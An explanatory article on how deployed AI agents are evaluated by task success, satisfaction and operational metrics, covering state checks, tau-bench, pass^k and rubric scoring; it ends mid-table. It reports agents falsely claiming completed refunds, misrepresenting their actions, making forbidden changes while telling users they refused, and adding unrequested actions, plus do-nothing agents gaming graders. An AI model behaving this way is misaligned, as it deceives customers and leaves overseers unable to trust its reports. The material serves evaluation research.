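# Task success, user satisfaction and customer satisfaction as outcome metrics for deployed AI agents

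## What outcome metrics measure and who relies on them

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as looking up a record or calling another program, and using the results to choose its next step. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines an agent as a system that takes in what is happening around it, acts on it partly on its own, and can use tools to reach the goals it has been given. A deployed agent does this for real users, outside a test. For example, it may answer a shop's customers, repair a company's code or match invoices to payments.

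Organisations that deploy AI agents often judge whether the agents work by a few outcome metrics, such as the share of tasks completed, the ratings users leave, and the share of customer conversations that end without a member of staff stepping in. Each metric describes what a run (a single attempt at a single task) achieved, and serves as a proxy for whether the user's problem was solved, which the organisation cannot observe directly.

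### Outcome, process and cost

A process metric describes how the agent carried out its task, such as how many steps it took, how many of its tool calls returned an error, and whether it chose the right tool. A cost metric measures the time, money or tokens the run used. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process and generate.

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the AI company Writer, gives formulas for outcome, process and cost metrics. The outcome metric, called the goal completion rate, is the share of tasks the agent completes. An agent that reviews 84 of 100 healthcare claims correctly scores 84%. The process metric for tool use gives the agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the sum by the number of times a tool could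 have helped. The cost metric converts tool calls into tokens at a fixed rate, adds the tokens the agent generated, and divides the total by the number of successful tasks. An agent that generates 2,000 tokens and makes 20 tool calls, counted at 100 tokens each, uses 400 tokens per success if it completes ten tasks.

That last formula divides by the number of successes, so any mistake in counting them carries over into the result. Suppose two of the ten successes were false passes, runs that passed although the agent had not done the task. The true figure is then 4,000 ÷ 8, or 500 tokens per success, instead of 400. If an agent skips work and reports it as finished, counting those runs as successes makes its tokens per success look too low.

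Evaluators also need to separate outcome from process within a single run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In practice, a test can mix outcome and process. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund has gone through but also limits the conversation to ten turns, so an agent that issues the refund on the eleventh turn fails if every check must pass.

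The distinction between task success and satisfaction is older than AI agents. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard on usability, defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals, efficiency as the resources used relative to the results, and satisfaction as how far people's responses to using a system meet their needs and expectations. These definitions don't imply that improving one improves the others.

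### Three families of outcome metric

The most direct way to measure an outcome is to define success in a written rule and have a grader apply it to each run. The grader can be a program, a test suite, a person or another language model. The task success rate is the share of runs that pass.

Users and customers report their satisfaction through star ratings, a thumbs-up or survey answers. Some organisations instead use a model to infer it from the conversation.

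Operational events that business systems already log also serve as proxies for both success and satisfaction. Examples are a conversation closing, a developer merging the agent's code into the shared codebase, and an invoice's status changing to "processed". The reasoning is that a customer who leaves has probably got what they came for, and that a developer would not merge code that does not work. These events are easy to count, and they cover the many runs that nobody rates. The reasoning is often right, but the log contains no evidence for or against it.

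Some event counts are only loosely related to outcomes. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, reports the number of agentic work units its agents complete. *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines a unit as one discrete task accomplished by an agent, but this can be processing a prompt, completing a reasoning chain or invoking a tool. An agent can do all of these without helping anyone. Axios (2026), in *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, warned that the units could become another vanity metric, since Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks.

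### A double charge

Suppose a shop charges a customer twice for one order, and the customer reports this in a chat with the shop's agent. The agent apologises and writes that it has refunded the second payment. The customer thanks it and gives five stars. However, the agent never called the refund tool, so the customer doesn't get the money back.

| Measure | Kind of metric | What goes on record |
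|---|---|---|
| Program looks for the refund in the payment system | Success by a stated rule | 0, a failure |
| Grader reads only the conversation | Success by a stated rule | Probably 1, a false pass |
| Survey after the chat | Satisfaction as reported | 5 out of 5 |
| Chat closed with no human involved | Operational event | One more conversation handled |
| Tool errors | Process | 0, because the agent called no refund tool |
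| Time and tokens | Cost | Probably lower than for a real refund |

Only the first row shows the problem. The second row belongs to the same family but does not show it, so a stated rule must also include a check of the payment system.

The customer's five stars are an honest answer, because the customer believed the message. The 2015 edition of the quality-management standard ISO 9000, whose definition the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces under *Customer satisfaction*, defines the term as the customer's perception of how far their expectations have been fulfilled. That perception was good at the time of the survey, but it will change when the card statement arrives, after the survey is over. According to the same entry, an absence of complaints does not necessarily mean high satisfaction. Some rules for counting resolved conversations, but not all, would stop counting the closed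 chat as resolved if the customer wrote in again within a set period.

The case is familiar to engineers who build these systems. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post on Salesforce's engineering site, opens with almost the same story, in which the customer leaves satisfied but the invoice is still open. Banerjee attributes this to the model deciding during the run whether to call a tool. With identical code and instructions, the agent may issue the refund in one run and only say it has in the next.

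Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claimed success in 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and a program checks the final state of the database. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. A little over a fifth of the runs in those two domains failed, so about one run in ten ended with a false claim of completion. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. These results show that agents do make such false claims, but the rate for a real shop today could be quite different, because the customers were simulated and newer models have since replaced those tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

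People also encounter agents misreporting their work outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, classifies 679 reports (10.3%) as agents misrepresenting the actions they had performed. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files without a working update despite reporting otherwise. Reports like this come from people who checked, so they would not include the customer in the double-charge case if that customer never looked at the statement.

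### Four parties, and whose satisfaction counts

The vendor that built the agent may be paid for the closed chat. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support interactions, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, and Salesforce and other providers are moving the same way. Under such a contract, the bill depends on how a completed task is defined. If a closed chat is enough, the shop pays the vendor even though its customer never received the refund.

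The business that deploys the agent wants lower costs and customers who come back. It tends to judge agents by measures that call centres already used for human staff, such as satisfaction scores, average handling time and the share of problems solved at first contact. In *Measuring What Matters*, Microsoft calls these trailing signals, which matter for tracking business results but do not show whether an agent is competent or improving. Microsoft sells contact-centre software and was introducing its own composite score, so it had a reason to criticise the old measures. But the double charge supports the criticism, because the cost to the shop comes later, through a second, angrier contact or a dispute with the card company, and may fall on a different department's budget.

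Some employees use the agent as a tool, and others fix the problems it leaves. What they do can show their opinion of it more clearly than any rating. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users, which appears in monitoring data only as an unexplained fall in usage.

The customer wants the money back and has the most direct interest of the four parties in the actual outcome, but usually has the least access to the records that would show it.

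"User satisfaction" and "customer satisfaction" can therefore describe different people. User satisfaction concerns the person who worked with the agent. In the chat about the double charge, that person is also the customer. But suppose a support employee asks the agent to make the refund, the agent reports that it has, and the employee gives it a good rating for saving five minutes. User satisfaction is high, but customer satisfaction is unknown because nobody has asked the customer. A vendor can also use "customer satisfaction" to mean the satisfaction of the shop, which is the vendor's own customer.

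In the best survey available, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees inside the organisation, 40% served external customers and 8% served other software. One team interviewed for the survey builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. The clinician is the user, but the patient has to wait if the paperwork is wrong. ISO's definition of a user covers both people who operate a system and people who use its output, so the standard does not settle whose satisfaction a dashboard should show, and anyone reading a satisfaction figure has to find out who answered the survey behind it.

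### How teams evaluate agents in practice

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot with real users, and interviewed 20 teams in depth.

The question behind that figure asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output, "whatever 'high quality' means in your context". It was in an optional second part of the questionnaire, and 31 respondents answered it for deployed systems. Of these, 74% ticked a human method, 52% a method that uses a model as judge or checker, and 42% automated rules. The human category included expert review, manual citation checks, crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The 74% is therefore the share that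 use human evaluation at all, and it is the paper's interpretation that they rely on it "primarily".

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human review. Two of them had the judge score its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence responses to experts and spot-checked a sample of the rest. In live use, people often gave the final approval. For example, an agent would diagnose a fault in a running service, and an engineer would carry out the repair. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

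Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal test set and worked from user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares results. The other five built their own test sets, one from scratch with expert answers and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, whether existing software or people doing the job.

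The teams gave practical reasons for this:

- In regulated fields there is little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own.
- Where each client has its own tools and its own style of dialogue, as with one team's communication agents, a standard benchmark does not carry over from one deployment to the next.
- Many tasks have no quick check. Code compiles or fails its tests within minutes, whereas the insurance team learns of a mistake through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.
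- The old way of working is often a tangle of software, documents and human procedure, which leaves no single baseline to compare against.

Delay matters most for outcome metrics. When the real result takes weeks to arrive, a team has to rely on an earlier signal, usually an expert's opinion of the output or a user's reaction to it. An expert who reads the double-charge conversation without checking the payment system will approve it. Interviewed teams also commonly compared the agent's time to completion with the time the old method took. This is a cost metric, and it also looks excellent when the agent skips the refund.

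Human review is also less reliable when the reviewers change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes one deployment in which changes in the mix of reviewers hid a real improvement in the agent's scores until the analysis adjusted for who did the rating.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample and ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. They found their first interviewees through their professional network and expanded from there. Most of the teams are in the Americas, with a few in Europe. Survey respondents came through events and an online course on agents, many of them linked to Berkeley, and through social media. The study covers systems that reached at least the pilot stage. It relies on descriptions from the people who built them, and the researchers did not audit the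 systems themselves. With 31 answers, chance alone could move the 74% by about 15 points in either direction.

A smaller survey, reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), found even less thorough evaluation. It covered 27 AI product companies connected to one startup accelerator, in December 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 63% had low confidence in their evaluation. Three of the 27 relied entirely on user feedback after deployment, so they would record the double charge as a five-star interaction.

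## Binary success: how a run is counted as passed or failed

A binary success rule scores each run 1 or 0. Writing the rule requires choosing the unit to count, the end state that qualifies as success, the grader that checks for it, and the runs to include in the denominator. Each choice can change the task success rate by many percentage points, even when the agent stays the same.

### The unit, the end state and the grader

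Suppose the customer with the double charge also asks, in the same chat, to change the delivery address. The agent changes the address but never issues the refund. The agent has one success out of two if the shop counts requests, but zero out of one if it counts conversations and requires the agent to complete every request.

A week later the customer complains, and a member of staff makes the refund under the same ticket, the record a support system keeps of a case. If success is counted by ticket, the case is solved, even though the agent didn't solve it. The customer's goal is to pay only once. In principle, that goal is the best unit to count, but it can span two chats, a phone call and a bank, and the shop may have nothing that links them.

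Someone also has to choose which end state counts as success. AlShikh and colleagues measure success against the goal "as defined by task owners", which leaves the choice to the business. For a refund, the business could count the run as passed when the request is on file, when the、payment system has an entry for it or when the money is back on the card. A later event is stronger evidence that the refund worked, but the business has to wait longer for it.

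A careful definition of success also covers what the agent must not do. In CRMAgentBench, the Salesforce test that Banerjee describes, a run fails if the agent refunds the right invoice but also alters another customer's record, or if it gets the right answer with a tool that the task forbids.

In a state check, a program grades the run by inspecting the records the agent was supposed to change. This suits customer service well because most requests there should end in either a specific change to a database or no change.

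### What goes into the denominator

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, the agent solves the customer's problem in 600 and fails in 150. In another 150 the customer leaves halfway, and in the remaining 100 the customer wants something the agent was never built to do.

| Conversations in the total | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| All except out-of-scope requests | 600 ÷ 900 | 67% |
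| All except abandoned conversations | 600 ÷ 850 | 71% |
| Neither out-of-scope nor abandoned | 600 ÷ 750 | 80% |

There are reasons to exclude both out-of-scope requests and abandoned runs from the total. A request for tax advice is little evidence of how well a shop's agent handles refunds. But if the agent itself labels requests as out of scope, it can exclude some of its own failures. Abandonment is harder to interpret, because some customers leave when something interrupts them and others leave because the agent has asked for the order number three times. Excluding all abandoned runs assumes that no customer left because of the agent.

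The mix of tasks also affects the pass rate, even when nobody excludes anything. The strongest model in Banerjee's results passed 96% of easy tasks and 66% of hard ones. It would score 93% with nine easy tasks for every hard one, and 81% with equal numbers. A shop that sends difficult cases straight to staff will therefore report a higher pass rate for the same agent than a shop that doesn't.

An exclusion rule badly distorted scores on tau-bench, the family of customer-service tests that includes the tau2-bench tasks in Advani's study. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that the original code treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors. It retried up to three times and then left the run out of the average.

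Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3%. The small model also scored higher on the retail and telecom tasks. When the researchers counted the faulty replies as failures, its airline score fell to 28.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's hardly changed.

The exclusions alone can't account for the gap. A score of 28.7% is 43 passes in 150 runs, and 43 out of 75 would be only 57%. The retries probably explain much of the rest.

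Yano and colleagues now count such a run as a failure if the agent caused the error and discard it if the simulated customer did. This is sensible for comparing models, but a live service might also count a run as failed when, for example, the payment system was down, because the customer still left without a refund.

### How a state check works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the original test at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has a retail and an airline domain, each with a database, a set of tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A run goes as follows:

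1. The designers write an instruction for the simulated customer and a list of the database changes a correct agent would make. The agent sees neither.
2. A language model plays the customer and opens the conversation. The agent replies, asks questions and calls tools, and the tools change the database.
3. When the simulated customer ends the chat, a program compares the final database with the expected one. Any difference scores 0.
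4. If the customer needed particular facts, the program also searches the agent's messages for them.

The score is the product of the two checks, so a run has to pass both. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the only correct change is to return the bottle and refund the right credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can otherwise word its messages freely and look up any information along the way.

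All this depends on each task having exactly one correct final database. If the instruction doesn't specify which card to use, two sensible conversations can end in different databases, and one of the conversations will be counted as failed. The designers looked for such gaps by running every retail task more than 40 times and inspecting the tasks that the agent rarely or never passed.

A later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. In this domain, the program tests assertions about the final state, for example that the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases. Any sequence of steps that restores service will pass. The designers generated these tasks by combining small faults, and verified automatically that applying all the listed fixes solves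 each task and that applying only some of them does not.

The framework also lets a task require certain actions, or require that a statement about the conversation be true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". A language model has to judge such statements, so some tau-bench scores depend on more than a state check. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that airline grading is fully deterministic, while retail grading adds a model-scored statement to the database comparison.

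The newest text domain is banking, which Sierra's *τ³-Bench* introduced in 2026. The agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents before it acts.

Scores in the older domains are now high. With the counting error fixed, Yano and colleagues measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 87% on airline, 81% on retail and 85% on telecom, and two open-weight models at about 98% on telecom. The best agents in 2024 scored much lower, with GPT-4o at roughly 35% on airline and 61% on retail. Banking is still difficult, and the top score listed by Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark independently, is 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max.

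### What the final state shows and what it leaves out

A state check catches actions that an agent takes but denies, as well as refunds that it only claims to have made. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on a task where a change to a company's systems needed approval from an advisory board. Models from one family made the change while telling the user that they had refused. A grader reading the conversation would record a safe refusal, and only a comparison of the database before and after the run revealed the change.

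A run also fails if the agent makes a change the customer didn't authorise, even one that might have pleased them, because the final database no longer matches the expected one. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a common pattern in the banking tasks in which the agent does what it should and then adds something, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

The check doesn't cover how the agent reached the final database state, a limitation Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Their policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips the confirmation leaves the same database as one that asks. Lookups don't change the database, so an agent could read a stranger's order history without affecting its score. The check also misses false statements, unless they concern one of the few facts the program searches for.

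Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks and kept tau-bench's own verdict on each run. Then they had GPT-5 judge the full record of each run on six further points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
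- whether it had really done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A pass that failed on any of these was a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. When corrupt successes no longer counted as passes, GPT-5's retail score fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it.

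The researchers then read all 131 corrupt airline successes and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show whether the judge missed others. All three models are from 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The rates also depend on a rule that any violation, however small, disqualifies the run, and the researchers themselves suggest weighting violations by risk.

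Whether a corrupt success is a false pass depends on what the organisation means by success. An agent that sent the refund but skipped a confirmation question still solved the customer's problem. If it made the right change but told the customer the wrong amount, the customer may contact the organisation again. For a bank, a skipped identity check could matter more than the task itself. The database comparison does not check for these failures, so an organisation that cares about them has to write them into the pass rule.

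### False passes and false fails in the graders

Some tau-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should explain this and leave the booking alone, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Their agent, which returned only empty responses, passed 38% of the original airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent of the time, and 6% of the retail tasks.

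A few other tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the agent's messages. An agent that printed the entire database would pass them.

Based on these findings, the audit set three requirements for a state check. The answer key should include every final state that a successful run could reach. The comparison should cover records that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. The required change should be complex enough that a trivial action cannot produce it. For tasks where the right action is no action, an extra check that the agent told the customer why it didn't act would keep a do-nothing agent from passing. Any team can also run a do-nothing agent through its own test, with almost no effort, to see how much of the score an agent can get without acting.

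False fails come mostly from wrong or incomplete answer keys. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks reports known faults in 24 of the 50, such as incorrect keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the policy. No agent listed there scores above 59%. On the 26 remaining tasks, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a score of 83.1%. The higher score does not necessarily mean that the agents improved, because the faulty tasks had been removed.

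Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three older domains, using an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others. But Yano and colleagues reported in October 2026 that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in the revised benchmark they worked from were still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't specify which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the answer key.

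GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95% of runs on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, but 28% on six that did. After the repairs, it passed 78% on those six. The repaired tasks were in Japanese, but that doesn't explain the improvement, since most models did worse in Japanese on the tasks that weren't repaired. An airline score in the high eighties may therefore be close to the highest possible on the original, unrepaired test.

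The simulated customer is another source of error. When Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found that the customer had made a mistake in 40% of retail conversations and a critical mistake in 12%. In telecom, where the phone's actual state constrains what the customer can say, the figures were 16% and 6%. Those simulators are now old, but the problem persists. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models, failed 63 of 342 runs. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

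Mistakes by the simulated customer can also help the agent pass. Cao and colleagues found conversations in which the customer confirmed an action and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent could not act. Such a run passes by accident if the right outcome was no change.

State checks also go wrong outside customer service, sometimes because they are out of date. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because live websites had changed their layout or addresses. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points. A company that redesigns its database without updating its grader could have a similar problem.

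### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If each independent run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Evaluators calculate either measure for each task, then average over tasks. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

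An agent that has a 90% chance of success on every task has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on half its tasks and has an 80% chance on the other half.

| | 90% on every task | 100% on half, 80% on half |
|---|---|---|
| One run (pass^1) | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of eight (pass@8) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| All eight (pass^8) | 43% | 58% |

The first pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The second is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, which is (1 + 0.17) ÷ 2, or 0.58. Raising the average success rate to the power of k therefore gives the correct pass^k only if every task is equally hard. Banerjee assumes equal difficulty when converting nine successes out of ten into a one-in-three chance of ten in a row.

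In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators run each task n times and count the c successes. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, four runs with three successes give six possible pairs, three of which contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 50%, while the estimate of pass@2 is 100% because every pair contains at least one success. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

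For a customer with one attempt, the relevant figure is pass^1, which is 90% for both agents. The 43% and 58% don't apply to that customer. A breakdown by type of request would help, since the second agent's chance of success is 100% on some requests and 80% on others.

Pass^k matters when someone depends on the same task succeeding every time, such as a business whose agent pays the same supplier every month. Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code that has tests. Pass@k is a poor guide for refunds, because the customer may not notice that the first attempt failed, and a second attempt after a success could issue the refund twice.

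The gap between pass^1 and pass^k also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of banking tasks on one run and 20.6% on all four runs. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model must pass some tasks nearly every time and many others rarely. The team can look at the rarely passed tasks one by one, which wouldn't help much if failures were spread evenly.

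Repeated runs are most important for detecting serious but rare errors. In 2,128 runs with nine models, Khurdi looked for damage, meaning changes that were both outside the task's scope and irreversible. No task in the main test set produced damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on the approval-board task in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%, so a single test run would have shown no damage 84% of the time. At that rate, it takes 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The study covers only 20 tasks in a simulated company, and its rates will not carry over to other agents, though the same calculation can be used with their rates.

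### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and the usual way to show its precision is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

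Suppose the shop checks 200 refund conversations and finds that 170 succeeded. The success rate is 85%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and a margin of error of about 5, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an 85% agent and an 88% one, the shop would need around 2,000 conversations with each.

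Published rankings often depend on smaller differences than this. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the top two entries in mid-2026 scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, a gap too small to justify preferring one over the other. The top three models on the banking tasks are within one point of each other, and even 1,000 independent runs per model would leave a margin of 3 points on each score.

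The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If an agent causes no damage in 16 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 16 runs are enough to prove the agent safe. Khurdi uses the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. For 16 runs without damage, the upper limit is about 21%, so the agent might still cause damage in about one run in five.

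Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks. Fifty tasks run four times each produce 200 results, but if each task either always passes or always fails, the three extra runs add nothing and the effective sample size is 50. At an 85% success rate, the margin of error is then 10 points instead of 5. The ± figures that Yano and colleagues print beside their scores are standard deviations over three passes through the same tasks, so they measure only how much a score varies on a rerun. Confidence intervals for new requests from a different set of customers would be wider.

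None of these intervals accounts for grader mistakes. After a million runs, the do-nothing agent would still pass 38% of the original airline tasks, with a margin of error of almost zero. Correcting for grader error requires a separate sample of runs that people have checked by hand.

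## Graded success: partial credit, rubrics and weighted scores

A graded success rule scores each run on a scale, usually from 0 to 1, so an agent earns credit for the part of a task it has done. Graded and binary scores can rank two agents in opposite orders.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt ten tasks, and every task has ten requirements. Agent A meets nine requirements in each task, while agent B meets all ten in six tasks and none in the other four. If the score is the share of requirements met, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.6. If an agent passes a task only when it meets all ten requirements, A gets 0 and B still gets 0.6.

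If the tasks are reports that a person will finish, the graded ranking is right, because the person has to write ten missing sections for A, one per report, and 40 for B. A's advantage shrinks if its missing sections are hard to find, since B's four blank reports are obvious.

If the tasks are payments to suppliers, the binary ranking is right. A payment with the correct amount, currency and date still fails if the account number is wrong, and A makes this kind of mistake every time. B pays six suppliers correctly, and staff can pay the other four by hand if they notice that B hasn't paid them.

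### Five ways to score a run

The simplest graded score is the share of requirements met, or the number met divided by the total.

A second method adds a bonus for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated a small software company and divided each of 175 office tasks into checkpoints worth points. Their partial score is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

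An agent that earns nine points out of ten scores 0.45, and the tenth point raises its score to 1. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points in an average task. The same runs therefore score 30%, 39% or 48%, depending on whether the metric is full completion, the partial score or the share of points earned.

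Rubrics allow some requirements to count more than others. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. The weighted score is

sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies this formula to 200 professional tasks, such as producing a workbook or slide deck from charts, blueprints and scans. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria per task and gave each a weight from 1 to 5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 73.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 71.9%. Rubrics can also subtract points. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers legal and financial questions, weights run from −10 to +10, and a response can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

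An expert can also judge which of two outputs is better without knowing who or what produced them. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several companies with human professionals in 44 occupations. Experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs to be as good as the professional's or better.

When there are many agents, evaluators can convert pairwise preference comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, an agent rated d points above another is expected to win a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. The two best models in *WorkFactory* (2026) have ratings of 1612 and 1565, which implies that the first would win about 57% of the time. Preference scores are relative, so an output can win a comparison and still be wrong.

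The last method expresses success in money or hours. Patwardhan and colleagues value a task by multiplying the time an expert needs for it by the median hourly wage. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an agent with that full value if its output beats or ties the expert's. To be conservative about partial credit, it gives no credit if the output loses.

To estimate hours saved, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a person reviews the model's output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is

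M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the person needs alone. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109, M was about 4.5 and w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, whereas comparing M directly with H makes the model look 90 times as fast. With these times, using a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%.

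This calculation gives no credit for a losing output. But when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs, they rated about half of them as acceptable, though weaker than the human's, so a person could often have started from the draft. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, and the formula doesn't account for the consequences of such mistakes.

The table applies these methods to agents A and B.

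| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoints with a bonus for completion | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Weighted rubric, where the requirement A misses counts five times as much as any other | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Share of comparisons won, if experts prefer the output that meets more requirements | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Value, at $100 per fully completed task | $0 | $600 |
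| All requirements must hold | 0 | 0.60 |

### A combined score: ACCORD

*ACCORD* (2026) combines graded and binary rules to score agents that shop or book travel for a user, played by a language model. There are 100 tasks in each domain. The user has a goal, such as buying protein powder, and a set of preferences, many of which the agent has to discover during the conversation. The benchmark uses four measures:

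- **Task completion** is 1 if the agent makes the purchase or bookings before it runs out of steps, and 0 otherwise.
- **Outcome score** is the average of the scores for each preference, which run from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the result doesn't meet the goal itself.
- **Task score** is task completion multiplied by outcome score.
- **Perfect outcome** is 1 only if the agent completes the task, meets the goal and fully satisfies every preference.

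For a single purchase with n preferences, the task score is

completed × goal met × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

where the first two terms are 0 or 1 and each r is the score for one preference. For a trip, the outcome score is averaged over the separate bookings.

An agent scores 0 if it misses a firm preference and earns partial credit if it misses one on which the user is flexible. If the user wants something unavailable, the agent earns full credit for a fallback the user accepts. Some preferences arise only when the agent mentions a feature the user hadn't considered.

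In one task, a lactose-intolerant user wants a protein powder that is dairy-free, gluten-free and non-GMO, in strawberry flavour, with 19 servings, for at most $45. The user will accept vanilla if strawberry is unavailable, and missing the non-GMO preference still earns 0.4. If strawberry is unavailable and the agent buys a vanilla powder that misses only the non-GMO preference, its task score is (5 + 0.4) ÷ 6 = 0.9 and its perfect-outcome score is 0. A protein bar would score 0 on both because the goal was a powder.

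These are the results with the standard prompt:

| Model | Shopping: task score | Shopping: perfect outcomes | Travel: task score | Travel: perfect outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
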